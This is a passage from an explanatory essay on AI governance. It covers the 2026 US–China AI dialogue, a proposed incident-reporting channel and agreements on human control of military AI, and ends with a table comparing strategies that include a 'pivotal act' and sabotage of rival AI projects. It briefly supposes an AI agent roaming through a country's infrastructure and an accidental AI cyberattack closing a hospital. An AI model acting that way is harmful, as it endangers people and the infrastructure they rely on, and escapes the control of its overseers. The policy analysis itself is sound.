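The larger weakness is that much of the plan is useless without a crisis, though Wilkinson and colleagues do not want one. The crisis would have to be frightening enough to change governments' priorities but mild enough to leave time to act. Yudkowsky would reply that the first crisis serious enough to persuade governments might also be the last. However, preparation requires little compared with a halt, and it would also help if governments decided to negotiate before anything went wrong.

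### The US–China dialogue

The two leading AI powers, China and the United States, have begun talks on AI, though these fall far short of treaty negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place during trade talks in the United States in September.

On 25 September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, in which the US promises another exchange "by November 2026" and China promises one in November.

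It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the session as due that month.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account called for AI to remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden and Xi had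 agreed in 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is broader, if both sides mean the same thing by it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

All of these are promises that commit the two governments to talk, warn each other and keep people involved in military decisions, but they do not require any AI developer to do anything. The rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November is binding, but it only restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and does not make anyone use the chips more safely. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it.

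The incident channel could be the most useful of the promises, but it still lacks details. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to do so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* adds that the rules should set a deadline for governments to report and consequences for failing to do so.

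An incident channel could prevent an accidental war. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either country could convince the other that an AI agent roaming through its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A warning sent before the victim noticed the agent would help. The channel would help less after a pivotal act. If an American company secretly disabled China's chips, officials in Washington might truthfully say they knew nothing about it, but China would have little reason to believe them.

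The dialogue could eventually lead to firmer commitments. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both wrote the same tests into law, companies in each country could no longer say that caution would let the other country win.

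There are few signs this is close. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that by November he was saying he and Xi both wanted regulations, but he did not say which. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the summit's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could manage. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

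### Comparing the routes

The table compares these routes with the three approaches discussed earlier. "Announced sabotage" means MAIM, and "negotiated halt" means an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and several depend on conditions that nobody controls. The step-by-step routes look best on consent and conflict partly because they require less of everyone, but none would reliably stop a determined developer from building dangerous AI.

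| | Pivotal act | Announced sabotage | Negotiated halt | Step-by-step routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice given** | None | General threat announced; individual attacks may be secret | Rules and penalties published, though a strike may come without warning | Most steps public; some defences secret |
| **Consent** | None from the targets | None from the targets, though rivals may agree on limits | From members only | From each participant for its own part |
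| **Speed** | Days, once the tool exists | Days to months for each attack | Probably years to negotiate | Months for some steps, years for most |
| **Durability** | Until others rebuild, unless the actor keeps control | Until the victim repairs or protects its project | Possibly decades, if inspections work and algorithms improve slowly | Defences and institutions can last; promises are easy to drop |
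| **Risk of conflict** | High | High, but lower with agreed limits | Low among members; high if a nuclear power refuses | Low from the steps themselves, but the race continues |
| **Risk of concentrated power** | High | Medium | Medium, since a few governments run it | Low at first, but one developer could still pull far ahead |
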